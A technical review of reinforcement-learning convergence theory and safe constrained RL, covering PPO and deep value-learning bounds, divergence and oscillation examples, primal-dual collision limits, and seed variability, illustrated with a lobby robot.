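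The result assumes exact gradients, a policy that starts with all actions equally likely, and training that starts equally often from every state, so bad luck and poor exploration don't explain the delay. The difficulty comes from delayed rewards along a chain of states. Until the policy has learned how to act in other states, the right action in a given state may look bad and lose probability. The gradient for an action is proportional to its current probability, so an action that has become very unlikely recovers very slowly. Li and colleagues proved that the learning time for a state is at least about the 1.5th power of the learning time two states earlier in the chain. The number of digits in the learning time therefore grows by at least about half with every two states.

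The researchers designed this worst case, and an ordinary navigation task may be nothing like it. Natural policy gradient, a variant that measures each step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities, also avoids the problem. Its convergence bound doesn't depend on the number of states and grows only with the square of the horizon. Li and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why PPO, which builds on a similar idea, does better in practice. However, that bound assumes exact gradients and a policy stored as a table, and PPO on a robot uses neither. Someone who knows only that an algorithm eventually converges has no basis for deciding when to stop training.

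### What the PPO theorems bound

In *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) analysed an algorithm close to the PPO that developers run, including its repeated passes over the same shuffled data. They treat each update as a slightly wrong step along the gradient. The error comes from using old data, and they prove that it grows at most in proportion to the distance between the current parameters and those that collected the data. Their theorem needs these assumptions:

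- The numbers of states and actions are finite, and rewards have a limit.
- The policy is smooth, so a small change in the parameters changes the logarithm of each action's probability by a limited amount, and the rate of this change also varies gradually.
- The *critic*, the learned function that predicts returns, yields advantage estimates of limited size whose systematic error never exceeds some number δ.
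- The learning rate η is small enough.

Training consists of C cycles. In each cycle, the algorithm records N steps and makes K passes over them in m small batches. In the simplified form that Döring and colleagues give, the theorem is

min E|∇J(θ)|² ≤ 2Δ₀/(ηCKm) + c₁η²K²m² + c₂ηKm/ε + 12σ²/N + 12T²Π²δ²

J(θ) is the expected return of the policy with parameters θ, and ∇J is its gradient. Δ₀ is the initial shortfall from the best achievable return, ε is the clipping range, σ² measures the noise in the samples, T is the length of an episode, and Π is the limit on how fast the log-probabilities change. The minimum on the left is taken over the policies at the start of every pass.

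The theorem therefore bounds the slope of the return. Where that slope is close to zero, small changes to the parameters hardly affect the return, which is true at the best policy but also at a local peak or on a plateau. A lobby robot that almost always parks gains almost nothing from slight changes to its probabilities, so it can satisfy the bound without ever crossing the lobby.

The bound also applies only to the pass with the smallest slope. If training runs for 1,000 passes and the slope is nearly zero at the start of pass 400, the inequality holds whatever the slope is in the other 999, including the last. The theorem doesn't identify which pass has the smallest slope or limit how bad the final policy may be.

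Running more cycles shrinks only the term containing C. A smaller learning rate reduces the terms with c₁ and c₂, and more data per cycle reduces the noise term, but the last term remains as long as the critic has a systematic error. The gradient can never exceed TΠ times the largest possible advantage. Once δ reaches about 29% of that advantage, the last term alone exceeds any possible squared gradient, so the theorem no longer rules out any possible gradient. Döring and colleagues caution that "all appearing constants are huge" and offer the result as structural understanding. They also consider an assumption about the critic unavoidable, because current theory can't guarantee how accurately a neural network predicts returns.

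*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) addresses this gap by analyzing the critic as it learns. The policy depends on the critic's predictions, and each change to the policy changes the returns the critic has to predict. To keep both errors under control, the proof requires a limit on the ratio of the policy's learning rate to the critic's. The theorem then bounds the *average* squared gradient over all updates, together with the critic's average error. This is stronger than a bound on the minimum because a policy picked at random from the run has a small expected squared gradient, but it doesn't guarantee a small gradient for the last policy.

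With suitable settings, the average squared gradient shrinks at least as fast as T^(−2/5), where T is now the number of updates. By this bound, a tenfold reduction may take about 3,200 times as many fresh episodes. The proof still needs the strong assumptions that the critic can represent the true value function exactly and that every relevant action keeps some minimum probability under every policy. In Andersson and Doherty's task with a stationary obstacle, the best policy had no randomness, so the minimum-probability assumption excludes that policy. Su and colleagues state that their guarantees don't cover unrestricted PPO with neural networks. Their experiments illustrate the mechanisms on problems of two and eight steps but don't test the predicted rate.

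In November, *Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) proved a similar result for a controller that plans ahead with a model. The result again bounds the smallest squared gradient and assumes the algorithm can compute averages exactly instead of estimating them from samples.

### Theorems for deep value learning

A theorem about the quality of the policy itself would be more useful to a safety engineer. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, September 2026) came closer to providing one. Deep V-learning trains a network to estimate the value of each state. To choose an action, the robot uses a model to predict where each available action would lead, then takes the one with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted value. Researchers have used this method to steer robots through crowds, so it suits the lobby robot well.

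Kolomeytsev splits the error in each update into six parts. They come from imperfect fitting of the network, repeated use of the same data, how the algorithm constructs its training targets, the mix of old experience in memory, poor choice of actions, and exploration. The theorem bounds the expected *policy loss*, the average return given up by following the learned policy instead of the best one. For a task of H steps, the bound is a weighted sum of the errors in the most recent H − 1 rounds of updates. In a 128-step task like the point robot's, errors from more than 127 rounds ago no longer affect the bound, and neither does the starting guess.

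The theorem doesn't establish whether the six errors become small. The exploration error, for instance, doesn't disappear with more data. If a robot makes random moves 10% of the time, the network learns the value of passing a person with those random moves included, so it undervalues a narrow pass that the robot could make safely without them. Kolomeytsev proves that the policy loss goes to zero for an idealized procedure that can restart the simulator from states drawn at random, uses each outcome once and scores every action exactly. For the version with a memory of old experience, which developers run in practice, Kolomeytsev gives a criterion for how the errors must shrink and constructs a case in which errors in scoring the actions keep the loss above zero permanently.

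A *deep Q-network* (DQN) is a neural network that replaces the table in Q-learning. In *Deep Q-Learning*, Ramaswamy and Hüllermeier (2021) examined its long-run behaviour. Their theorem allows continuous states, unlike most of the theorems above, but still requires a finite number of actions. The *Bellman error* is the gap between the network's estimate Q(s, a) and the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′). They prove that training minimizes the average squared Bellman error over the states and actions that keep occurring in the long run, and use this to explain why a trained network can do very well in some tests and badly in others. If the lobby robot hardly ever met a crowd at the dock during training, the result places almost no limit on its errors there.

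A small Bellman error is weak evidence of a good Q-function. In *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm*, Wang and Ueda (2021) calculated that the Bellman error is typically 10,000 to 100,000 times more sensitive to some patterns of error in the Q-function than to others, so it can be small even when the network is far from the correct values. Ramaswamy and Hüllermeier also assume that the network's parameters stay within limits, which rules out divergence.

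### How value estimates can diverge

Value learning can diverge when it combines function approximation, bootstrapping, and off-policy data. In function approximation, states share parameters, so a change to one state's estimate affects others. In bootstrapping, the algorithm uses its own estimate of the next state's value as part of the target. Off-policy data come from a different policy than the one the algorithm is evaluating.

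The effect occurs even in a system with a single parameter, w. State X always leads to state Y, which ends the episode. All rewards are zero, so the true value of both states is zero. The approximation gives X the value w and Y the value 2w. Initially w is 1, with γ = 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.1. An operator takes over whenever the robot reaches Y, so the data contain only the move from X to Y.

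The estimate for X is 1 and its target is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, so the algorithm raises w by a tenth of the difference, to 1.098. But this also raises the estimate for Y to 2.196, which moves the target further away. Every update multiplies w by 1.098, and after 100 updates w is about 11,500.

This runaway growth stops if any one of the ingredients is removed. If the values were stored in a table, changing the value of X would not affect Y. Without bootstrapping, the target would be the actual return, which is zero. If the robot learned from its own complete episodes, each update at X would be followed by an update at Y, which would multiply w by 0.6 and more than cancel the growth.

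Wang and Ueda give the general condition. Estimates can grow exponentially if

γ ∇Q(s, a) · ∇max Q(s′, a′) > |∇Q(s, a)|²

holds throughout training and nothing else limits the next state's value. In words, an update has to raise the discounted estimate for the next state by more than it raises the estimate for the current one. Successive states of a robot look much alike to a network, so the two estimates tend to rise together. DQN reduces the danger by computing targets with an older copy of the network, which it refreshes every few thousand updates, but Wang and Ueda still observed it diverging in realistic settings. They propose a variant whose loss never increases when the copy changes, and it learned several Atari games that ordinary DQN could not. What converges, though, is the loss. The proof doesn't establish that the policy is good.

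Researchers have also looked for conditions under which Q-learning converges when its estimates are weighted sums of fixed features. *On Gaussian approximation for entropy-regularized Q-learning with function approximation* (2026) notes that the algorithm may diverge without assumptions that link the training policy to the features. *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro, 2008) gives such conditions for continuous states and a fixed training policy that keeps trying every action. Gopalan and Thoppe point out that these conditions amount to a training policy that is already close to optimal, and a developer who had such a policy would have little need for the algorithm.

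In *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, Mehta and Meyn (2026) showed that Q-learning can settle on the wrong policy even when its features can represent the true Q-function exactly. Their example has two states, two actions and two parameters. The training policy mostly follows the current estimates and explores a little, which earlier work had shown to keep the parameters bounded. Training has two stable end points, one of which corresponds to the wrong policy. Mehta and Meyn ran it 500 times from the same starting point between the two, and the runs split roughly equally. In general, they can't rule out an endless cycle with two parameters, and more complicated behaviour is possible with more than two. Completely random training actions led to the correct answer in this example, but in their one-parameter example random actions could make learning diverge.

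### A policy that never settles

Estimates can stay within limits while the policy keeps changing. Gordon observed this in 1996 with SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that uses the value of the next action actually taken instead of the best one. Young and Sutton (2020) give a very small example in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*.

A robot at A can go left through B and then D, or right through C and then E. The rewards on the left route are −1 and then 1, for a total of 0. The rewards on the right are −1 and then 3, for a total of 2, so the robot should always go right. However, the approximation has to give B and E the same value, and C and D the same value.

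The algorithm alternates between two steps. It finds the values that best fit the states on its current route, and then switches to whichever route looks better from A:

| Current route | Shared value of B and E | Shared value of C and D | Value of going left (to B) | Value of going right (to C) | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Right |
| Right | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Left |

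When the robot goes left, it correctly learns that 0 points remain from B and 1 from D. Since C shares its value with D, the right route now looks better. When the robot goes right, it correctly learns that 2 points remain from C and 3 from E. Since B shares its value with E, the left route now looks better. The robot therefore changes route after every evaluation, forever. All its errors are in the states it doesn't visit, whose values it needs to compare the routes.

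Real algorithms update the values and policy more gradually, but even a shrinking learning rate doesn't always stop the alternation. Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2023) recount in *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* that SARSA's parameters can keep oscillating within a limited region, a behavior known as *chattering*. They bounded how fast a version of SARSA approaches such a region. Earlier proofs of convergence to a single point required the policy to respond only weakly to changes in the estimated values. Combined with a limit on the parameters, this requirement can force the policy to act almost at random.

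Gopalan and Thoppe explain chattering by dividing the space of possible parameters into regions, one for each greedy policy. Within each region, updates pull the parameters towards that region's target point. If two neighbouring regions each have their target inside the other, updates push the parameters to the border from both sides. The parameters can then approach a single point on the border while the greedy policy keeps switching between two sets of actions. A developer who saw the parameters settle could wrongly conclude that the behaviour had settled too.

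One demonstration used a variant of DQN on a problem with two states and two actions, with features that could represent the optimal Q-function exactly. Three runs started from the same parameters, which already gave a nearly optimal policy. One run converged to the optimal policy, another converged to a policy worse than the initial one, and the third ended up switching between two policies that were also worse than the initial one.

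Oscillation also weakens the guarantees on performance. In *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bertsekas (2018) describes methods that alternate between approximate evaluation and improvement as stable but not convergent. If the error in the value estimates stays within a fixed limit in every state, the policies' performance eventually stays within a bounded distance of the best possible. For methods whose policies are certain to converge, that bound is smaller by a factor of 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.99, the bound for an algorithm that may oscillate is therefore 100 times larger. These are worst-case bounds, so an oscillating policy may still perform well. They also depend on a limit on the error in every state, which Young and Sutton note that most practical algorithms do not provide.

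### Reliable convergence to the worse route

Young and Sutton swapped the two rewards on the left route, so that the robot receives 1 and then −1. The left route's total is still 0 and going right is still worth 2, but this small change replaces the endless alternation with reliable failure.

If the robot goes left, it learns that B is worth 0 and D is worth −1. C shares D's value of −1, so the right route looks worse and the robot keeps going left. If the robot goes right, it learns that C is worth 2 and E is worth 3. B shares E's value of 3, so the robot switches to the left route and stays there. From any starting policy, a single round of evaluation and improvement leads to the worse route. Multiplying all the rewards by 1,000 would increase the loss from 2 points to 2,000 without changing the robot's choices, so the final policy can be arbitrarily poor.

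This run looks ideal by the usual signs because it converges quickly, it gives the same answer every time, and its predicted return is correct. But repeating it from different seeds wouldn't reveal the better route.

Young and Sutton ran Q-learning and two actor-critic methods 30 times each on this example, and all three consistently settled on the worse route. On the alternating example, Q-learning oscillated, while the actor-critic methods settled on a random mixture of the two routes. Young and Sutton also trained small DQNs on versions in which each state had its own input but the network was too small to represent every value. With two hidden units, 23 of 30 runs ended with values that favoured the worse route, and the other seven gave both routes similar values and oscillated. With four hidden units, the network learned to perform well, but very slowly.

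Young and Sutton argue that a larger network won't always solve the problem, because the world a robot acts in will often be too large for its network to represent, however large the network is. They note an exception for policy-gradient methods that use only complete recorded returns. Such a method follows an unbiased estimate of the true gradient, so with a suitably shrinking learning rate it can't cycle and isn't pushed away from the best policy it can represent. It may still stop at a local peak or learn very slowly. Most methods rely on a critic because recorded returns are noisy. PPO usually mixes recorded rewards with a critic's predictions, so the exception doesn't fully cover it.

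### The distance to a real robot

The requirement for finitely many states and actions is partly a technicality for a robot, because a digital controller reads and sends numbers with limited precision, so its observations and commands are finite in number. But there can be so many of them that a theorem applies and still gives a bound too large to use. If the lobby robot has 256 settings each for speed and steering, it has 65,536 possible actions, and the constant c₂ in Döring and colleagues' bound grows in proportion to that number.

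Partial observation is a deeper problem. The theorems assume that the policy receives the full state, but a robot's sensors detect only part of it. A safe situation and an unsafe one can therefore produce the same sensor readings, much as B and E shared one value in the example. Kolomeytsev's framework allows the full state to include hidden information and treats the robot's limited view as a further source of error. Anyone applying the framework must still show that this error is small.

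The theorems also assume fixed rules for what follows each action. In self-play, every other car changes its behaviour whenever the policy changes, so each car's environment is not fixed. Theorems about a single learner therefore don't apply directly to Gigaflow or GPUDrive, even with a perfect critic and complete information. These results don't include a separate limit on collisions either, which needs its own analysis.

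Because their counterexamples show that convergence isn't assured, Mehta and Meyn recommend training many times, estimating the performance of each resulting policy, and keeping the best. In their two-state problem, simulation could easily separate the good policies from the bad ones. For a robot that rarely fails, this approach depends on how precisely developers can measure the failures.

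## Safety limits that hold on average but not for the final policy

A developer can set a limit on how often a robot collides instead of fixing a penalty for collisions. The usual training method raises the penalty when the robot collides more often than the limit allows and lowers it when the robot collides less often, which tends to make the policy swing between dangerous and overcautious. Classic theorems guarantee that the average collision rate over all the policies produced in training comes close to the limit. But the developer releases only one of those policies, and its collision rate may be well above the limit. Newer theorems cover the final policy, but not yet for the neural networks that control most learned robots.

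### A price for collisions

Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π and C(π) its expected cost, such as the number of collisions per trip. The constrained problem is to

maximize J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where d is the limit. Take the lobby robot again, with the collision penalty removed from its reward. The careful policy now earns 70 points and never collides. The fast policy earns 88.1 points on average and collides on 20 of every 1,000 trips. Suppose the limit is 10 collisions per 1,000 trips, so d is 0.01, and the robot knows only these two ways of driving. Its best option is to toss a coin before each trip, which earns about 79 points and uses up the limit exactly. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, note that the best policy for a constrained problem is random in general, whereas an ordinary problem always has a best policy without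 randomness.

The standard approach combines the two quantities in the *Lagrangian*:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

The number λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, is the price of one collision in points of reward. *Primal-dual* training adjusts the policy and the price in a loop:

1. The algorithm improves the policy for the reward minus λ points per collision.
2. It measures the collision rate C and changes the price to λ + K(C − d), or to zero if that would be negative. K sets how fast the price moves.

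The loop searches for a penalty, so the developer no longer has to guess one. As with a fixed penalty, the lobby robot's fast policy is better below 905 points and its careful policy is better above that. At exactly 905, every mixture of the two is equally good, and so is the fast policy on its own, even though it breaks the limit. Finding the correct penalty therefore doesn't guarantee a safe policy. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, warn against this *scalarization fallacy*, the belief that the right penalty turns a constrained problem into an ordinary one.

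### Why training swings past the limit

Suppose the penalty starts at zero, K is 1,000, and the algorithm finds the best policy for the current penalty in every round. The fast policy exceeds the limit by 0.01 collisions per trip, so each round using it adds 10 points to the penalty. The careful policy is 0.01 below the limit, so each round using it subtracts 10 points.

| Round | Price | Best policy at that price | Collisions per 1,000 trips |
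|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Fast | 20 |
| 91 | 900 | Fast | 20 |
| 92 | 910 | Careful | 0 |
| 93 | 900 | Fast | 20 |
| 94 | 910 | Careful | 0 |

From round 91 on, the policies alternate forever between 0 and 20 collisions per 1,000 trips, so their average is exactly the limit of 10. A developer who stops after round 93 releases a policy at twice the limit, although stopping one round later would have given a policy that never collides. Lowering K would keep the price closer to 905, but the policies would still alternate.

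A neural network changes more gradually, so its collision rate rises and falls in waves. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains these waves with control theory. The training algorithm sets the penalty for collisions from a running total of past violations, a method engineers call *integral control*. The penalty keeps rising as long as collisions exceed the limit, even if they are already falling, and peaks only when the collision rate is back at the limit. By then the penalty is too high, so the policy becomes more cautious than it needs to be, and the penalty falls until the robot is colliding too often again. The penalty therefore lags the collision rate by a quarter of a cycle, a pattern Stooke and colleagues saw when they trained a simulated four-legged robot.

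In their experiments, raising K so that the penalty weight reacted faster made the waves shorter and smaller until they disappeared. The robot also earned less reward, because the penalty weight jumped between extremes and left it little opportunity to learn its task. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) found in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that a higher learning rate made the waves faster but no smaller. The results probably differ because the method they tested uses one learning rate for both the policy and the penalty weight, so raising it doesn't help the penalty weight catch up with the policy.

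Stooke and colleagues instead changed how the algorithm computes the price:

λ = K_P × (current excess over the limit) + K_I × (running total of the excess) + K_D × (latest increase in cost)

This method is PID control, a standard industrial technique named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. As before, the penalty per collision can't go below zero. The proportional term lowers the penalty as soon as collisions start to fall, which damps the oscillations as a shock absorber damps a spring. The derivative term raises the penalty when collisions are increasing, even if they are below the limit.

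They added this rule to PPO and tested it in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move towards goals among hazards. The robots range from a simple point to a four-legged machine with 12 joints. To compare methods, Stooke and colleagues added up the excess over the limit across all training rounds, without letting safe rounds offset unsafe ones. The proportional term reduced this total in all four tasks they examined, over a wide range of K_I. That makes training safer and easier to tune, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the final policy. In a small test by Ding and colleagues, PID control kept training steady but settled on a policy that earned much less reward than the best available. The test used the same step size for every method, so more tuning might have helped.

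### What an average guarantees

The classic theorems apply to a mixture policy, and the running total of the excess shows why they hold. If the multiplier λ starts at zero and does not hit zero again, it equals K times the total excess, so the average excess over T rounds is λ/(KT). If λ stays bounded, this average shrinks towards zero as T grows, whatever the individual policies do.

After 1,000 rounds in the lobby example, the penalty on collisions is 900, and the policies have exceeded the limit by an average of 0.0009 collisions per trip. A mixture of all 1,000 policies has 10.9 collisions per 1,000 trips, close to the limit of 10, but 545 of those policies each have 20.

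An operator would have to store all 1,000 policies and draw one at random before each trip to benefit from the guarantee. Lu and colleagues object that this takes a lot of memory and that the limit holds only on average over the draws. If a manufacturer instead drew one policy for each robot it sold, more than half of the robots would run at twice the limit for their entire service lives.

Averages can also hide violations during training. Müller and colleagues compare two ways of measuring violations over many episodes. *Weak regret* adds up C − d for every episode, so a very safe episode cancels an unsafe one. *Strong regret* adds up only the positive values. When the lobby robot alternates between its two policies, its weak regret stops growing, while its strong regret grows by 0.01 every second round.

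They showed the difference on a randomly generated problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, in which reward and safety conflict. The standard method kept violating the limit throughout training. It still scored better on weak regret than their own method, which settled on a safe policy.

The number of safety violations matters most when a robot learns on real hardware, because later safe trips don't undo an earlier injury. No learning method can bring that number to zero without prior knowledge. Müller and colleagues point out that a learner in an unknown environment can't tell that an action is unsafe until it has tried it at least once. A shield can block unsafe actions, but someone has to supply the knowledge it relies on.

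### Guarantees for the last policy

Methods with guarantees for the last iterate usually remove the sudden switch at 905 points through *entropy regularization*, a bonus for randomness with strength τ. The lobby robot then drives fast with probability 1/(1 + e^(−g/τ)), where g = 18.1 − 0.02λ is the gain from driving fast after subtracting the expected penalty for collisions, and λ is the penalty per collision. With τ at 1, the probability is 52.5% at a penalty of 900 and 47.5% at 910. The collision rate now moves only between 10.5 and 9.5 per 1,000 trips, so it hardly matters in which round the developer stops.

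However, the bonus lowers the return somewhat because it rewards randomness that the task doesn't need. A tighter tolerance requires a smaller τ, and at τ = 0.01 the robot again switches almost completely between 900 and 910. The algorithm then has to change the penalty in much smaller steps, which is one reason high precision takes so long.

Ding and colleagues proved that the final policy converges for two methods that update the policy and the penalty weight (the Lagrange multiplier) together. Their regularized method comes within ε of the best return and within ε of the safety limit after about 1/ε⁶ updates. It handles one constraint and keeps every action above a minimum probability. Their optimistic method predicts the next policy and penalty weight, then corrects both. It needs only about log²(1/ε) updates, but the proof assumes that training can start in any state and that all optimal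 policies visit any given state equally often. The speed also depends on an unspecified constant, and Lu and colleagues caution that such constants may have no upper bound.

Müller and colleagues extended the regularized approach to several constraints, and their version needs about 1/ε¹⁰ updates when the environment is known. They also proved the first strong-regret guarantee for an efficient primal-dual method in an unknown environment. Over K episodes, the regret grows at most in proportion to K^0.93. Because this is slower than K, the share of episodes that exceed the limit by a given amount must approach zero. But the bound on that share shrinks so slowly that reducing it tenfold takes around 100 trillion times as many episodes. In their simulations, the method did much better than the bound.

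*Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, September 2026) lowered the bound on the number of episodes needed in an unknown environment from the 1/ε¹⁴ implied by the earlier analysis to 1/ε⁶. This holds when the learner keeps all its past data and its policy class can represent every update exactly. If the learner uses only fresh data, as PPO does, the bound rises to 1/ε¹⁰. The result also covers environments with very many states, provided that their rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features, or that the learner's value functions meet a similar condition.

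All these proofs assume that some policy satisfies every limit with a margin to spare. In Tran and colleagues' bound for learning from stored data, halving this margin multiplies the number of episodes needed by 64. A developer who sets a limit close to the best any policy can achieve may therefore have to train for much longer.

Lu and colleagues followed in October with a bound of 1/ε^3.5 for a method that updates the policy once per change in the penalty weight. With two policy updates per change the exponent falls to 2.75, and with many it approaches 2. They dropped the *coverage assumption* of many earlier proofs, which requires that a run can start in any state, including, for a robot, a fraction of a second before a collision. Their algorithm first finds a nearly optimal policy for the initial penalty weight. The basic proof assumes exact values stored in a table. The 1/ε^3.5 rate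 also holds for a simple policy based on features, but the features' error must then shrink like ε⁴, so a tenfold tighter tolerance would require features 10,000 times as accurate.

These exponents make an enormous difference when someone wants more precision:

| Result | Environment | Cost of tolerance ε | Increase for a tenfold tighter tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, regularized | Known | 1/ε⁶ updates | 1 million-fold |
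| Müller and colleagues | Known | 1/ε¹⁰ updates | 10 billion-fold |
| Müller and colleagues | Unknown | 1/ε¹⁴ episodes | 100 trillion-fold |
| Tran and colleagues, stored data | Unknown | 1/ε⁶ episodes | 1 million-fold |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy update | Known | 1/ε^3.5 gradient evaluations | About 3,200-fold |

If training to a given tolerance takes an hour, training to one ten times tighter takes about four months if training time grows as 1/ε^3.5, and 114 years if it grows as 1/ε⁶. These rates are upper bounds, so real training may be much faster. The bottom two rows aren't directly comparable, because Lu and colleagues count exact gradients, and a robot would need many episodes to estimate even one of them well.

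The tolerance also applies to the safety limit. If the lobby robot's limit is 10 collisions per 1,000 trips and the tolerance is 1, the final policy may still have 11. Ding and colleagues prove that training against a slightly stricter limit, here 9, can remove the remaining violation entirely while slightly reducing the return.

None of these theorems covers a neural network trained by PPO. Tran and colleagues leave continuous actions and neural networks to future work, and Lu and colleagues do the same for large control tasks. The experiments in both papers are small. Tran and colleagues trained on one synthetic problem for 15,000 policy updates and plotted single runs, because averaging over seeds can hide the oscillation. The regularized version was much steadier than the standard one.

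### Benchmark results with neural networks

Larger experiments have had mixed results. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) added more robots and tasks to Safety Gym and compared eight constrained methods with ordinary PPO. In 20 navigation tasks, simulated robots had to reach goals, press buttons, push boxes or drive in circles without touching obstacles or entering forbidden areas. The limit was a total cost of 25 per episode.

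Ordinary PPO exceeded the limit in all 20 tasks, by a factor of up to 33. The constrained methods were far safer, but each still exceeded the limit in 6 to 13 tasks. Across all eight methods, 87 of 160 results were over the limit. Some were over by only a few percent, which could be due to chance, while others were more than five times the limit.

PPO with the standard price loop exceeded the limit on the fewest tasks, six. However, it met the limit on some of the others by hardly doing the task. When the four-legged robot was supposed to walk to goals, for example, it had a cost of zero but earned only 5% of the reward that ordinary PPO did.

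PPO with PID control exceeded the limit in 11 tasks, although Ji and colleagues report that PID control reduced the share of training spent far above the limit. Both can be true because a method can reduce large swings and still settle slightly above the limit. CPO, which corrects each policy update to keep it within the limit, also oscillated less than the standard loop but ended above the limit in 12 tasks.

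The methods did much better when the limit applied to a walking or swimming robot's speed. They met it in 44 of 48 results, and the standard loop had 98% fewer violations than ordinary PPO but earned 45% less reward. Ji and colleagues connect the difference to randomness, because the navigation tasks place obstacles and goals at random while the speed tasks vary little from one episode to the next. A lobby robot's work is more like the navigation tasks.

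### Harm that a limit on the average permits

Even a final policy that meets its limit on average cost can do great harm in a single episode. Suppose a robot receives one point of cost for every step in which it touches something, an episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the limit is an average of 25 points per episode. A policy that brushes against furniture for 25 steps in every episode meets the limit. So does a policy that touches nothing in 39 of every 40 episodes and spends the whole of the other one pushing against a person. The limit restricts such 1,000-point episodes to at most one in 40.

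Discounting can loosen the limit further. Ding and colleagues and Lu and colleagues define the expected cost with a discount factor, as is usual for returns. With the lobby robot's discount factor of 0.99, a collision ten seconds into a trip counts as only 0.37 of a collision. If all its collisions happened at that point, the robot could have 27 per 1,000 trips and still meet a discounted limit of 10. Stooke and colleagues avoided this by limiting the undiscounted cost of an episode.

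A developer can instead limit the *conditional value at risk*, which is the average cost of the worst runs, such as the worst 5%. This gives rare disasters more weight, but it is still an average. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, argue that some tasks need a limit that holds on every run. A 0.99 probability of landing an aircraft safely may not be enough, and a car that stays in its lane only on average could cause a catastrophe.

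Their method gives the robot a safety budget at the start of each run and subtracts every cost from it. The policy receives the remaining budget as an extra input, so a robot that has almost used it up can learn to drive more carefully. An ordinary constrained policy doesn't have this information and drives the same way after nine contacts as after none. Once the robot exceeds its budget, it receives a large fixed penalty at every further step. The method changes only the environment, so developers can combine it with PPO or almost any other algorithm.

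Sootla and colleagues prove that, as the penalty for exceeding the safety limit grows, the best achievable result approaches that of a problem that forbids exceeding it. In training, though, the penalty has to be finite, so a policy can still score higher by exceeding the limit. A limit that must hold on every run may also be impossible to meet. If a person can walk into a robot that is standing still, no policy can guarantee a run without contact.

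## What repeated and prolonged training runs show

Theorems about the final policy don't yet cover neural networks, so researchers test how dependable training is by repeating it and by running it longer than usual. Runs with identical settings can produce both good and useless policies. Within a run, a single update can change what the policy does in many situations, and a policy that performs well can get worse if training continues.

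### Same settings, different policies

A random seed fixes the network's starting parameters, the exploration noise and the order in which the algorithm processes its data. Small early differences can grow because each policy gathers its own training data. If the lobby robot happens to pass people on the left in its first hour, most of what it learns will be about passing on the left.

*GzDRL* (2026) trained a simulated drone to hover, running PPO for 500,000 steps five times with one seed and five times with different seeds. The runs with the same seed had identical parameters at every checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy). With different seeds, no checkpoints matched, and the final return averaged 18.08 with a standard deviation of 1.27, or 7% of the mean. The same seed gives the same policy only if the simulator is exactly repeatable. In a common alternative setup, where the simulator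 and controller exchange messages with variable delays, repeated flights from identical starting states drifted apart.

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) made the problem widely known in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They ran one algorithm ten times on a simulated cheetah with the same settings, split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two average learning curves differed so much that they could have come from different algorithms. At the time, many papers reported five runs or fewer.

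*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) shows how to choose the number of runs for a fair comparison of two algorithms. The number depends on how large the difference between the algorithms is relative to the spread between seeds. If their average returns differ by one standard deviation, then by the usual calculation, a test with five runs of each algorithm has only about a 29% chance of detecting the difference. An 80% chance requires about 17 runs of each.

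More runs narrow the confidence interval around the average return, but they don't make the policies more alike. For the drone, five runs give a 95% interval of about ±1.6 around the average. Five hundred runs would shrink it to about ±0.1, but the next policy's return could still easily be 1.3 points above or below the average.

Averages are especially misleading when runs either succeed or fail. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill and loses one point per step, up to 200. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses a language model to devise learning algorithms, tested one of these algorithms with ten random seeds. Eight runs solved the problem, with returns between −154 and −121, and two failed, with returns of −200. The mean was −144.9, which is within the range of the successful runs. Three seeds picked at random from these ten would miss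 both failures 47% of the time.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) ran algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games and found that comparisons based on the usual handful of runs could easily come out differently. They recommend reporting the *interquartile mean*, which drops the best and worst quarters of the results, along with confidence intervals computed by resampling the runs. This mean suits comparisons between algorithms because a few lucky runs hardly affect it, but it discards the worst runs, which matter most for safety. Dropping the two best and two worst Mountain Car runs gives an average of −134.6 and removes both failures. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the share of runs that exceed each score, which keeps the failures visible.

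### Fifty trainings of an industrial controller

Gu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained SAC, TD3 and DDPG 50 times each on the Industrial Benchmark, a simulation of a generic industrial process. The controller has to bring an output to 70 and hold it there while limiting energy use and wear. SAC's results varied widely, while each TD3 or DDPG run either solved the problem or got stuck on a very bad policy. In one failed TD3 run, the controller drove the output to 100 instead of 70.

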